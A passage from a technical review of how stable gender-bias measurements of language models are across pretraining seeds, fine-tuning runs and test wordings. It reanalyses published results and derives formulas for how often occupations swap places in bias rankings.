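D'Amour and colleagues report an F statistic for each task, 9.66 for similarity and 7.91 for pronouns. In a standard analysis of variance with 20 fine-tuned models per checkpoint, it is

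F = 20 × (variance of the five checkpoint averages) / (average variance within a checkpoint)

Their text and a table caption define the ratio in opposite directions. The p-values they print are the ones that the standard ratio gives for five groups of 20, so it is reasonable to assume the standard form. An F value then converts into an intraclass correlation (ICC), which here is the share of the variation between single models that comes from the pretrained checkpoint:

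ICC = (F − 1) / (F + 20 − 1)

Pretraining accounts for about 30% of the variation in bias correlation for similarity (8.66 / 28.66) and about 26% for pronouns (6.91 / 26.91). The fine-tuning seed accounts for the rest.

The results of Sellam and colleagues allow a similar estimate. If B is the variance between pretraining seeds and W is the variance between pronoun models on the same seed, then an average of five models from one seed has a variance of B + W/5, and an average of five models picked at random has a variance of (B + W)/5. The ratio of the first variance to the second is 1 + 4 × ICC, where the ICC is B/(B + W). The published standard deviations of these averages, 0.11 and 0.05, give a ratio of 4.84 and so an ICC of 0.96. Because those figures are rounded, the true ICC could be anywhere from about 0.66 to 1, but even the bottom of that range is more than double 0.26.

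Part of the apparent conflict comes from wording. Sellam and colleagues attribute most of the variance to pretraining, but they are describing averages of several models, which cancel out much of the fine-tuning noise. If D'Amour and colleagues had compared averages of 20 pronoun models, pretraining would have accounted for 1 − 1/F, or 87%, of the variance in those averages too. The gap between 0.26 and 0.66 remains, however, because both figures refer to single models.

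How the two teams trained their pronoun models could explain the gap. Sellam and colleagues froze the encoder's weights and trained only a small two-layer network on the encoder's output. The seed of this second stage cannot change the encoder, so pretraining should account for more of the variation. D'Amour and colleagues describe their pronoun models as fine-tuned, which normally means that all the weights change.

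D'Amour and colleagues may have frozen the encoder for the pronoun task. Webster is an author of both 2020 studies, and Webster and colleagues froze the encoder for pronouns but fine-tuned the full model for similarity. The accuracy figures of D'Amour and colleagues would fit the same setup, since by the same conversion pretraining accounts for 71% of the variation in pronoun accuracy but only 19% of the variation in similarity performance. If they did freeze the encoder for pronouns, freezing cannot explain why their ICC for gender was so low.

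Webster and colleagues trained each public checkpoint five times on each task, and freezing the encoder did not make the gender results steadier. For BERT Base, the bias correlation had a standard deviation of 0.08 on the pronoun task, where the encoder was frozen, and 0.09 on the similarity task, where the whole model was fine-tuned. For BERT Large, the figures were 0.03 and 0.02. The two tasks are different tests, and a standard deviation from five results is very imprecise, but a large effect of freezing should have been visible.

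However, Sellam and colleagues also fine-tuned all the weights of their 25 checkpoints on tasks unrelated to gender. One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Two models with the same pretraining seed disagreed on 6.4% of ordinary test items, and two with different pretraining seeds disagreed on 9.9%. On a harder set, where shared words wrongly suggest that the second sentence follows, the figures were 11.7% and 18.1%. In both sets, about two thirds of the disagreement occurred even with the same pretraining seed, so changing the seed added about a third. That is close to the share that D'Amour and colleagues found for gender and well below the 0.66 or more for frozen encoders. This is the best indication that freezing matters, though it comes from another task and concerns single answers, not a bias correlation.

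The small number of pretraining runs may matter just as much. With five checkpoints, the usual 95% interval around the pronoun ICC of 0.26 runs from about 0.08 to 0.76, which overlaps with the range for Sellam and colleagues. This interval is rough, because D'Amour and colleagues warn that their data probably do not meet the assumptions behind such calculations. Among the five seeds that Sellam and colleagues examined closely, four were similar and one was very different. A study with five checkpoints will get a high or a low estimate depending on whether it includes such an outlier.

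The two studies also used different sizes of BERT. Freezing the encoder is a plausible part of the explanation, but settling the question would require running the same gender test on the same checkpoints with the encoder frozen and unfrozen. Under either estimate, a single pretrained checkpoint may not represent its recipe, and under the lower one, a single fine-tuned model may not represent even its own checkpoint.

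### Retraining an occupation classifier

Many practical systems fine-tune a downloaded encoder on a modest set of labelled examples, and the choice of examples is another source of random variation. Jourdan, Loubes and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?*, using about 400,000 online biographies, each labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 occupations. The task is to predict the occupation from the text, much as a job recommendation system might.

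The researchers drew 50 random samples at each of four sizes: 10,000, 20,000, 50,000 and 120,000 biographies. Every sample had the same proportion of men and women in each occupation as the full collection. They used 70% of each sample to fine-tune DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and the rest to test it. They trained all 200 models the same way, and accuracy ranged from 0.72 to 0.86.

One measure is the gap in true positive rates. For surgeons, this is the share of female surgeons whom the model labels correctly minus the same share for male surgeons, so a negative gap means that the model misses women more often. In the small samples, most gaps for surgeons were negative, but some were positive. The sign also varied for physicians on another measure, the share of all women whom the model labels as physicians minus the same share for all men. Most of these gaps were positive, but some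 were negative. Someone with one small sample could therefore report a bias in either direction. The variation shrank as the samples grew.

The test sets changed along with the training sets, so these results may not show 50 models with 50 different gender biases. A sample of 10,000 contains 51 female surgeons, and only about 15 of them end up in the test set, so one more correct answer raises the rate for women by almost 7 percentage points. Even if the model never changed, chance differences in which 15 women were tested would give the rate a standard error of about 12 points, which is enough to flip the sign of a modest gap. *Is a Fairness Metric Score Enough to Assess Discrimination Biases*, a shorter version of the study by Jourdan, Pons and colleagues, also stresses this dependence on the test set.

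The steadier results at 120,000 biographies also need some caution, because two random samples of that size from the same collection share almost a third of their biographies. The study is good evidence that a gender gap from one small dataset is unreliable. It only weakly supports the claim that each training run has its own ranking, because it did not separate the effect of the model from the effect of the biographies used to test it. Testing all 200 models on one large, fixed set of biographies would have separated the two.

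### Seeds in generative models

For generative models, the closest equivalent to the BERT experiments is *PolyPythias*, which has ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. These models are tiny by 2026 standards. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds at each size, except in two runs of the largest model where training had been unstable.

The individual answers were less consistent. The study measured agreement between seeds on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000 of training, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000, and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. During the same period, each run was settling on its own final answers. The runs started to agree and then diverged while their accuracy remained similar, as one would expect from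 an underspecified procedure.

The seeds shared one clear tendency on gender, a sudden shift towards male words between steps 100 and 1,000, as the models learned to match pronouns to the gender of nouns. After that, the gender-bias scores varied widely between seeds. The study did not rank occupations, and its authors do not think the variation reflects real differences in bias. They suspect it comes from the tests, which are small and contain poor items. They did not test this conjecture, but the same suspicion applies to the BERT results, because Winogender scores each occupation on only four sentences per pronoun.

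## The case that the test produces much of the change

Much of the instability may instead come from the tests. Many use few sentences, with partly arbitrary wording, and count an answer as fully stereotyped even when the model gives it only a slightly higher probability than the alternative. If such weaknesses account for most of the change, models from two training runs could have nearly the same associations and still produce different rankings.

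### How near ties become large changes

Many stereotype tests present two versions of a sentence, one stereotyped and one not, and record only which version the model rates as more probable. Call the difference between the two log probabilities the margin. Suppose that an item's margin averages m across training runs, and that changing the seed moves it by a standard deviation of s. If the margins follow a normal curve, the share of runs that give the less common answer is

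share = Φ(−|m| / s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When m is zero, the share is 50%, and two runs disagree on the item half the time. When m equals s, the share is 16% and two runs disagree 27% of the time. When m is twice s, they disagree only 4% of the time. A tiny seed effect can therefore flip an item, as long as the model's average preference is equally tiny.

The test score is the percentage of items that get a stereotyped answer. If the answers to different items vary independently between runs, the standard deviation of the score is at most 50/√N percentage points, where N is the number of items. It reaches this maximum when every answer is equally likely to be stereotyped or not. The maximum is 3.8 points for 172 items and 1.2 points for 1,636.

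Rankings have the same weakness, because an occupation ranks ahead whether its lead is 0.01 or 2. Winogender's coarse scores make this worse.

Near ties are common enough that small rounding differences between runs change some results. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested reward models, which score a chatbot's possible answers during its training. They turned Winogender into pairs of sentences that differ only in the gender of a pronoun, with 240 female–male pairs, and recorded which version each model scored higher. They then scored the same sentences again with a different batch size, the number of texts processed at once. Depending on the model, 2% to 20% of the Winogender decisions changed, compared with 0.2% to 4.3% on StereoSet. The models' weights were the same both times, so these changes cannot reflect a change in gender associations.

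Adding an instruction to complete the text changed 9% to 32% of the Winogender decisions, though some of those changes may also be due to rounding. Without the instruction, three of the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied closely clearly favored one gender, and all three still favored the same gender with it. The other two started near an even split, and their preferences reversed. One preferred the female version in 51% of pairs without the instruction and 41% with it, and the other went from 47% to 53%.

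Ghazaryan and Dönmez suggest that gender preference depends largely on the individual training run, because the five models do not all favor the same gender. But the models also differ in size, training data and the pretrained model they started from, and each is represented by a single checkpoint. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the training run from the effects of these other differences.

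### Ten BERT models on two tests

In *How Reliable are Model Diagnostics?*, Aribandi, Tay and Metzler (2021) pretrained BERT Base and BERT Large five times each to measure how the seed affects the results of several tests. The runs of each size differed only in their seed, and even the hidden words were the same.

The table gives the scores of all ten models on StereoSet and on CrowS-Pairs, another collection of paired sentences. Each score is the percentage of pairs in which the model prefers the stereotyped version, so 50 is neutral. The table lists the mean and standard deviation over five seeds, along with 50/√N, the upper limit on the standard deviation if the N pairs flip independently.

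| Test and category | Items | BERT Base | BERT Large | Limit for independent items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, occupation | 172 | 54.9 ± 4.5 | 58.0 ± 4.2 | 3.8 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 262 | 58.2 ± 2.5 | 61.1 ± 1.7 | 3.1 |
| CrowS-Pairs, all | 1,508 | 57.1 ± 2.8 | 60.3 ± 1.7 | 1.3 |
| StereoSet, occupation | 1,636 | 60.5 ± 0.6 | 61.4 ± 0.8 | 1.2 |
| StereoSet, gender | 496 | 59.1 ± 0.7 | 62.4 ± 2.0 | 2.2 |
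| StereoSet, all | 4,226 | 57.4 ± 0.7 | 59.0 ± 0.7 | 0.8 |

The occupation scores for BERT Base are the clearest evidence that the choice of test matters. On CrowS-Pairs, one run could easily score near 50 and look neutral while another scored near 60. On StereoSet, the same five models all scored close to 60. Since the models are identical, the difference in spread must come from the tests. (Both tests treat gender as a separate category, so the occupation items are not specifically about gender, and neither test ranks occupations.)

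StereoSet's larger number of items explains part of the difference. Going from 1,636 items to 172 should multiply the standard deviation by √(1,636/172), or 3.1, raising it from 0.6 to about 1.9. The observed standard deviation is 4.5, but with only five runs, a gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

Another reason Aribandi and colleagues had predicted a wider spread on CrowS-Pairs is that its score multiplies the probabilities of all the words around the demographic term, so errors in many probabilities can build up. StereoSet's single-sentence items use only the probability of the demographic term.

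Many items split the five models three to two, which Aribandi and colleagues compare to a coin flip. This item noise could account for the whole spread on StereoSet. The 0.6 for occupations would result if about a quarter of the items were completely random and the rest never changed.

Item noise cannot explain the full CrowS-Pairs result for BERT Base. Its standard deviation of 2.8 is more than twice the limit of 1.3, and with five runs, chance would produce a value that high only about once in a thousand times. Unless many of the items are near-duplicates, some checkpoints must have preferred the stereotyped version more often across the whole test. The checkpoints could differ in how strongly they stereotype, or in something else that affects many pairs, such as how they handle rare words.

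Tests based on the models' internal vectors were even less stable. Aribandi and colleagues used Sentence Encoder Association Tests (SEAT), which put words into bland sentences and compare the angles between the resulting vectors. The sign of the result shows which of two groups of words lies closer to an attribute. The sign often differed among the five seeds, and some results were statistically significant for one seed but not for another. Even for a single checkpoint, the result often depended on whether the researchers used the vector for the whole sentence or the vectors for the words of interest.

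Aribandi and colleagues think this is because pretraining rewards correct word probabilities but does not directly constrain the angles between sentence vectors. If they are right, vector tests are a poor basis for rankings, and sign changes in their results are weak evidence about pronoun probabilities.

The ten models performed about equally well on ordinary tasks. After fine-tuning, BERT Base scored 91.2 ± 0.3 on judging whether a text is positive or negative, and 71.3 ± 1.2 and 92.1 ± 0.2 on two tasks that involve deciding whether one text supports another. The test explanation predicts this stable accuracy, but so does underspecification, a connection Aribandi and colleagues make themselves. They recommend drawing conclusions only about the checkpoint tested, and trying any new test on a range of models before relying on it.

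### Rewording the sentences

Keeping the checkpoint fixed and changing only the wording isolates the effect of the test. Delobelle and colleagues did this with one BERT checkpoint and eleven templates, most of them meant to add no meaning, such as "This is the [occupation]". They drew 20 random sets of occupations and calculated a SEAT bias score for each set with each template. If two templates measured the same thing, the sets that scored highest with one should also score highest with the other.

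Templates agreed poorly when scores were computed from the vector for the whole sentence. Scores from "There is the [occupation]" and "The [occupation] is there" correlated at −0.07, even though the templates use the same words, and scores from "The [occupation] is a person" and "It is the [occupation]" correlated at −0.48. Templates agreed much better when scores were computed from the vector for the occupation word, with correlations as high as 0.97. Random sets from the same occupation lists tend to resemble one another, which lowers these correlations, so templates might agree better on occupations with very different scores.

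Rewording can also reverse the direction of a gender score. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (*Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, 2022) reworded existing templates, keeping their content similar, and tested them on RoBERTa. One test applied the prior-corrected score of Kurita and colleagues to a list of personality traits. With the template "[person] is [trait]", 21.74% of the positive traits leaned male. Changing "is" to "was" raised the share to 66.52%, and changing it to "can be described as" lowered it to 6.09%.

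The result is strong evidence that wording can cause sign flips. It is weaker evidence about rank reversals, because the traits would stay in the same order if the new verb moved them all by a similar amount.

Seshadri and colleagues found a similar reversal in a test about occupations. The model reads a sentence about someone in a job, then the same sentence with "man" or "woman" in place of the job, and decides whether the second follows from the first. The right answer is always neutral, since the job does not reveal the person's gender. The difference in the share of neutral answers between "woman" and "man" sentences was −0.114 in the active voice and 0.175 in the passive.

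They also reworded seven templates that test whether a model reads different emotions into sentences about men and women. Of the 40 new versions, 13 led to a different conclusion from the original. A significant difference disappeared in nine of these, a new one appeared in three, and the direction reversed in one.

Verbs and conjunctions can carry gender associations of their own. *Using Natural Sentences for Understanding Biases in Language Models* (2022) compares templates such as "The [occupation] said that" with naturally occurring sentences, and checks whether the templates are gender-neutral once the occupation is deleted. The results were very sensitive to the choice of verb and conjunction.

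Rewording the test can also reverse which of two models appears more biased. In *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022) added harmless clauses or adjectives to Winogender sentences, or replaced words with synonyms. They measured bias as the share of sentence pairs in which changing the pronoun's gender changed the answer. On the original sentences, a system built on SpanBERT, a relative of BERT, was less biased than a small question-answering model, UnifiedQA, but it was more biased when an adjective was added before the occupation.

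They also took 100 random samples, each a tenth of the list of occupations, from the test that compares a job with "man" or "woman". The scores of three models overlapped so much that their order varied from sample to sample. A comparison of two model variants on a short list of occupations would have the same problem.

The number of men and women in the test data can matter as much as the wording, though how much it matters depends on the measure. In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) trained a RoBERTa model to predict people's occupations from their biographies. They then correlated its gender gap for each occupation with the share of women in that occupation's training examples. When they measured the gap in precision, the share of predictions of an occupation that are correct, the correlation was 0.63. It fell to 0.38 after they removed biographies from the test data until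 each occupation had equal numbers of men and women. The correlation for the gap in true positive rates hardly changed, from 0.78 to 0.75.

Different tests can also disagree about which models are most biased. Delobelle and colleagues compared eight measures on five public encoders and found correlations near zero between several pairs of measures. But with only five models, a correlation must reach about 0.88 to be statistically distinguishable from zero. The comparison also used only one checkpoint per encoder, so some of the disagreement could come from the training seeds.

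In a larger sample of 16 reward models, the amount of gender bias on Winogender had a rank correlation of only 0.38 with the amount on StereoSet (p = 0.15). Of the five models Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied closely, the one with the least gender bias on Winogender had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on StereoSet.

### Wording and question format in generative models

Recent chatbots are also sensitive to wording, although a single headline figure can overstate how much. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether they agreed with 200 stereotyped statements. It put each question in five equivalent ways and set the temperature to zero to minimise random variation. The answer varied for 17.1% of the combinations of model and statement.

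That figure includes changes unrelated to wording. For a fairer comparison, Gan and colleagues compared sets of three different wordings with sets of three identical calls. Answers varied in 10.5% of cases with different wordings and in 6.3% with identical calls, so repeating the same wording produced more than half as much variation as changing it.

The ranking of the eight models was mostly stable across the equivalent wordings. Individual answers can change without changing a ranking based on hundreds of them. The ranking was less stable when Gan and colleagues presented the same statements in four task formats, and 9 of the 28 pairs of models changed places.

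Gan and colleagues also estimated how much the result of a small test can differ from that of a broad one. They defined each model's reference score as its average over 360 templates that varied the task, role, viewpoint, tone and wording. With 200 answers from a single template, the average error was 10.63 percentage points, and 20.6% of model pairs were in the wrong order. With 200 answers drawn at random from all the templates, the error was 1.86 points, and 4.8% of pairs were in the wrong order. Both tests used the same number of answers, so the improvement came from the more varied conditions. However, a different set of templates would give different reference scores.

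Ambiguity seems to be a major reason for this sensitivity to prompts. *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations* (2024) tested generative models on questions about gender and identified ambiguous items as a cause of the sensitivity in advanced models. When nothing in the text settles the answer, a small change in the prompt can determine which answer the model gives.

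The format of a question can have an even larger effect. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) compares questions about one person or group with questions that force a choice between two. For example, the first kind might ask whether a school should hire Mary as a maths teacher, and the second whether it should hire Mary or James. The paper measures gender bias on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no preference. On one set of stereotypes, a model with 70 billion weights scored 0.82 when it had to choose, but between about −0.09 and 0.09 when it considered each option separately. When the context contained enough information to settle the answer, the two formats no longer gave significantly different results.

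Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that direct comparison exposes a hidden bias. But a forced choice would also turn a slight preference into a consistent one, so the high score need not mean a strong preference. Either way, the difference between the formats is not random noise, since each could give the same answer every time. Two tests of gender bias can therefore measure different behaviours, and a ranking from one need not hold for the other.

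The same concern applies to the seed experiments on generative models. The *PolyPythias* researchers suspected that unreliable tests caused the variation in gender-bias scores. The models' internal representations stayed similar across seeds on seven language tasks, including coreference resolution, so the runs had learned much the same about language in general. But none of those tasks measures gender associations. The researchers had also used a version of CrowS-Pairs that left out many of its known faulty items, so the omitted items cannot be the main cause.

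### What a weak test cannot explain

A serious objection to blaming the test is that bias correlations cluster by pretraining seed, as Sellam and colleagues found. If the scores varied only because of random measurement error, pronoun models built on the same pretrained BERT would have scores no more alike than any others. So the pretrained checkpoints must differ in some way that affects the scores.

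This clustering rules out pure random error, but the test could still be weak. An encoder's weights fix its answer to a given sentence. One checkpoint might happen to lean slightly towards "she" in a particular sentence about a paramedic. Models trained on top of it may all inherit that lean, especially if the encoder is frozen, and so cluster on that sentence. The lean might disappear in a different sentence about the same paramedic. Clustering therefore shows that the checkpoints differ on the test's sentences, but not that they treat the occupation differently in general.

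Sellam and colleagues compared seeds 0 and 1 with a resampling test, which addresses part of this concern. The test accounts for which occupations were chosen, so a few unusual jobs are unlikely to explain the difference. But the researchers tested both seeds on the same two Winogender templates for each occupation, and resampling the occupations cannot show whether other sentences would have given different results.

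Tang and Jiang provide evidence that prior correction could make template scores misleading. With the correction, seeds seemed to differ in how much their scores fluctuated late in training, but most of this difference disappeared when they used plain pronoun ratios instead. They attribute the difference to estimating the prior from a single template. But scores from different seeds correlated at only about 0.60 with or without the correction, so the correction doesn't explain why seeds score occupations differently.

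Pronoun ratios may also fluctuate because they compare two very small probabilities. If so, the ratios should be steadier for occupations where "he" and "she" together have most of the probability. Tang and Jiang compared checkpoints from late in training and found only a weak relationship between this combined probability and the steadiness of the ratio. Small probabilities are therefore unlikely to explain most of the fluctuation within a run, and they may not explain the differences between seeds either.

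### Crossing seeds with templates

To separate the effect of the training run from that of the test, researchers would have to score the same occupations with many seeds and many templates, using every combination. The log pronoun ratio would be a suitable score because it preserves the size of each preference. For occupation o, seed s and template t, the score has four parts, apart from any lean that all occupations share:

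x(o, s, t) = a(o) + b(o, s) + c(o, t) + e(o, s, t)

Here a is the occupation's average over all runs and sentence templates. b is how much one run shifts that occupation in every template, and c is how much one template shifts it in every run. e is the shift specific to that combination of run and template.

b should be large if each run really has its own ranking, and e should be large if the test produces most of the change. Researchers can't separate b from e with a single template, because both appear as a difference between seeds.

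Averaging over T templates separates them, because it divides the variance of e by T but leaves b as it is. Writing A, B, C and E for the variances of the four parts, the expected correlation between the occupation scores of two runs is

correlation = (A + C/T) / (A + C/T + B + E/T)

The table shows what this predicts if the correlation is 0.60 with one template, as in Tang and Jiang's results. For simplicity, it sets C to zero.

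| Templates averaged | Runs differ in every sentence (E = 0) | B and E are equal | Runs differ only in particular sentences (B = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

If the correlation rose to 0.97, researchers could test a single public checkpoint with 20 varied templates and get a ranking close to that of another run. If it stayed at 0.60, adding more templates would not make the checkpoint representative, and researchers would need more training runs.

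Tang and Jiang carried out a small part of this experiment, with five BERT seeds and two templates, "is" and "works as", which gave qualitatively similar results. They did not report how closely the seeds agree when the two templates' scores are averaged, but others could calculate this from the scores they published for every seed and template. It would still be a weak test, because two such similar templates may share the same peculiarities.

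A full version of the experiment for encoders would need no new pretraining. Running the 25 BERT checkpoints of Sellam and colleagues on 20 templates and Tang and Jiang's 923 occupations would mean processing 461,500 short sentences. Researchers could do the same for small generative models with the *PolyPythias* checkpoints. For the model with 160 million weights, these include three extra runs that changed only the data order and three that changed only the starting weights, so the experiment could also begin to show which of the two moves occupations in the ranking.

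## How often two occupations swap places

A model's overall lean towards men or women (its level) can change while the order of the occupations stays the same, so unstable scores alone don't show that occupations swap places.

In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, for 75 stories about a worker in each of 106 occupations. They inferred the main character's gender from the name. At least 80% of the characters were women in 35 occupations, while at least 80% were men in only five. GPT-2 XL, an older model without the later training that chatbots receive, wrote about men in 82% of its stories.

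Despite this lean towards women, the ten models ordered the occupations much as people do when they rate how male or female each job seems. Chen and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau (τ), the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau ranged from 0.46 to 0.74. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in opposite orders is (1 − τ)/2, so the models' rankings reversed roughly 13% to 27% of pairs relative to the human ratings.

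Some of that disagreement is sampling noise. If a model writes about men in 10% of its stories for an occupation, an estimate of that share from 75 stories has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. The median occupation was less than 20% male in all ten models, so many occupations were only a few points apart. A strong lean towards one gender can therefore make the order harder to measure, even if it does not change it.

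OLMo 3 also came to write female characters more often while keeping the broad order of occupations. Gadhia and colleagues estimate that the odds of a female character were 3.14 times as high at the last checkpoint as at the first, which would take an occupation from 10% women to 26%, or from 50% to 76%. Their statistical model applies the same factor to every occupation, so it cannot detect reordering. The rates for individual occupations do show the order, and male-dominated jobs remained the least likely to have a female character.

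### Fluctuations after the loss has levelled off

The most detailed evidence on encoders comes from a 2022 study by Tang and Jiang. They combined 893 professions that other researchers had collected from Wikipedia with 60 stereotypically male or female ones and removed duplicates, leaving 923. They scored these at 29 checkpoints from each of five BERT runs and at 62 checkpoints from the only RoBERTa run available to them.

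To find out whether the scores settle once the training and validation loss stops improving much, they looked at the second half of training, from step 500,000 of one million for RoBERTa and from step one million of two million for BERT. For each profession, they calculated the coefficient of variation of its pronoun ratio across these late checkpoints, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

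For RoBERTa's plain ratios, the coefficient of variation ranged from 0.21 for the steadiest profession to 0.95 for the least steady. A profession with an average ratio of 2 and a coefficient of 0.95 has a standard deviation of 1.9, so its score depends heavily on when training stops. When Tang and Jiang repeated the calculation for a shorter period at the end of training, the fluctuations were smaller but did not disappear.

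However, the coefficient of variation does not show whether professions changed order or their ratios all rose and fell together. Suppose every profession's ratio doubles at one checkpoint and halves at the next. Each profession then has a coefficient of 0.33, well within RoBERTa's range, but no two professions swap places. Some of RoBERTa's fluctuation was probably shared across professions in this way. If all 923 professions had fluctuated independently, a few would probably have stayed nearly constant, but even the steadiest had a coefficient of 0.21.

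Correlations are better evidence of reversals than coefficients of variation because they do not change when all the ratios double. Late checkpoints of the RoBERTa run correlated strongly with one another, in some cases above 0.80, so the order was steadier than the coefficients of variation suggest. Fluctuations in many individual professions still weakened the correlations.

Results were less consistent between BERT runs with different seeds. Tang and Jiang averaged each profession's ratio over the late checkpoints of each run, then correlated these averages between runs. The correlations were about 0.60, and all were above 0.40. This is well below the 0.9 expected if the training text and the model's design almost entirely determined the ratios.

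The averaging also removes much of the fluctuation within each run, so 0.60 overstates the agreement between single checkpoints from different runs. If late checkpoints of the same BERT run correlate at 0.80 (a value borrowed from RoBERTa) and their deviations from the run's average are unrelated, single checkpoints from two different runs would correlate at only about 0.49.

Tang and Jiang left the public BERT checkpoint out of these comparisons because the researchers who retrained BERT had not managed to replicate it exactly. They published its scores, though, so others could check how closely it agrees with the five runs. A similar test is possible on older generative models. *PolyPythias* mentions ten GPT-2 training runs, in two sizes, with 600 intermediate checkpoints each.

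### Common and rare professions

Tang and Jiang found almost no relationship between how common a profession is and how steady its score is. The correlation between frequency and coefficient of variation was below 0.20 in absolute value for both encoders. If rankings come from the training text, scores for common professions should be steadier than scores for rare ones, as Du and colleagues found for words in static embeddings.

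The frequency result is not strong evidence against the text view. Tang and Jiang could not count words in the training text, so they used counts from Google's Ngram service, which covers books going back to 1700. Many of the counted uses do not refer to jobs. "Model" was the most frequent lowercase word on the list, and most occurrences of "Miller" are capitalised, presumably because it is a surname. Word frequencies are also so uneven that a few very common words can dominate an ordinary correlation.

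Their test also measures changes within a run. A rare profession could have a steady score in one run and a quite different but equally steady score in another. To find out whether rare professions swap places more often between seeds, researchers would have to compare each profession's frequency with how much its score differs between runs.

### How an unstable prior inflates the scores

Prior correction made some of Tang and Jiang's BERT seeds appear to fluctuate much more than others because it divides the plain ratio by the prior, and both vary. If they vary independently, with coefficients of variation of 0.3 and 0.4, the corrected ratio has a coefficient of variation of about √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. Every profession's score uses the same prior, so an unstable prior makes all 923 professions look less stable.

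A good estimate of the model's general lean should rise and fall with the professions' ratios. If the prior did this, the correction would reduce the fluctuation, because dividing one by the other would cancel their shared movement. The inflated scores suggest that the prior also varied for reasons specific to its own sentence.

This is unsurprising because Tang and Jiang estimated the prior from a single, unusual sentence. "[blank] is a [blank]" has two of its four words hidden, whereas BERT's pretraining hides about 15% of the text. *Stereotype and Skew* (2021) uses a similar correction for longer sentences about two people, such as a physician who hires a secretary. It notes that the method assumes a model can still tell whom the pronoun refers to when both professions are hidden.

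The choice of sentence also matters. *Using Natural Sentences for Understanding Biases in Language Models* reports the average ratio of "he" to "she" for 17 templates, each filled with the full list of professions. The average was 1.5 for "The [occupation] cried because" and 4.0 for "The [occupation] drove because". One verb can change the average ratio this much, although these averages are not priors because the sentences include the profession. If a profession has a ratio of 2, it leans male when divided by 1.5 but female when divided by 4.

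Averaging the logarithm of the prior over several templates would make the corrected score vary less. If ten templates varied independently, the prior's coefficient of variation in the example would fall from 0.4 to about 0.13, and the corrected score's would fall from 0.5 to about 0.33. The reduction would be smaller if the templates shared a peculiarity.

Dividing by a prior that all occupations share does not change their order within a checkpoint. It can slightly change their order when scores are averaged over several checkpoints, because each checkpoint is divided by its own prior and some therefore get more weight. This effect was evidently small for BERT, since the correlations between seeds were similar with and without the correction.

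### From a correlation to a share of swapped pairs

If the scores from two runs are jointly normal, we can use their correlation of 0.60 to estimate how many pairs of occupations swap places between the runs. For two occupations chosen at random, we subtract one score from the other in each run. The pair has swapped if this difference is positive in one run and negative in the other. The two differences have the same correlation as the scores, r, because the subtraction doubles both the variances and the covariance.

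A correlation is the cosine of an angle, so let θ = arccos(r). After rescaling, we can picture the two differences as the shadows of one arrow on two lines that meet at the angle θ, with the arrow equally likely to point in any direction. The shadows have opposite signs when the arrow points into either of two wedges, each θ wide. A full circle is 2π, so the probability is 2θ/2π:

share of pairs that swap = arccos(r) / π

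This formula is another form of Greiner's relation, τ = (2/π) arcsin r, which connects Kendall's tau to an ordinary correlation. Hansen and Luo (2023), in *Robust Estimation of Realized Correlation*, trace the relation to Richard Greiner in 1909 and an equivalent result to Sheppard in 1899. The table applies the formula to the 425,503 possible pairs of 923 professions.

| Correlation between two runs | Share of pairs that swap | Number of pairs |
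|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 37% | 157,000 |
| 0.60 | 30% | 126,000 |
| 0.80 | 20% | 87,000 |
| 0.90 | 14% | 61,000 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 43,000 |

Even at a correlation of 0.95, which most researchers would consider excellent, one pair of occupations in ten swaps places. At 0.49, the estimate for single BERT checkpoints, about a third of pairs would swap.

These figures are only illustrations, because pronoun ratios are not normally distributed. Ratios for female-leaning jobs all lie between 0 and 1, while those for male-leaning jobs have no upper limit. Kendall's tau stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation, such as taking logarithms (*Dependence in elliptical partial correlation graphs*, 2020), so the formula works if r is calculated on a scale where the scores are normal. Log ratios are probably closer to normal, but Tang and Jiang correlated the plain ratios.

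The difference could be moderate. If the log ratios were jointly normal with a standard deviation of 1, a correlation of 0.60 between plain ratios would correspond to about 0.71 between log ratios, and the share of swapped pairs would be 25% instead of 30%. Hansen and Luo tested a closely related formula on two non-normal distributions, one of them skewed, and found it a good approximation, but they warn that other distributions can depart from it substantially.

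Plain ratios also give female-leaning jobs very little weight in the correlation. Ratios of 4 and 8 differ by 4, while ratios of 1/8 and 1/4 differ by only 0.125, although each pair differs by a factor of two. Female-leaning jobs could therefore swap places often without affecting the correlation much. Counting the swapped pairs in Tang and Jiang's published scores would avoid both problems and need no formula.

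### The chance that a particular pair is reversed

Whether "nurse" and "carpenter" will swap depends mainly on how far apart their scores are, so the average over all pairs is a poor guide. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out the mathematics for people who compare things like handwriting samples. Someone who compares the same two samples on several occasions may not always prefer the same one, because the impression each sample makes varies. To apply this to language models, we can treat each training run as an occasion and an occupation's score as the impression it makes.

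If the scores vary normally between runs, the chance that a run puts two occupations in the opposite order to their average order is

P(reversal) = Φ(−d / (σ√(2(1 − ρ))))

- Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
- d is the gap between the two occupations' average log ratios over many runs, taken as positive.
- σ is the standard deviation of an occupation's log ratio between runs, which the formula assumes is the same for both.
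- ρ is the correlation between the two occupations' deviations from their averages.

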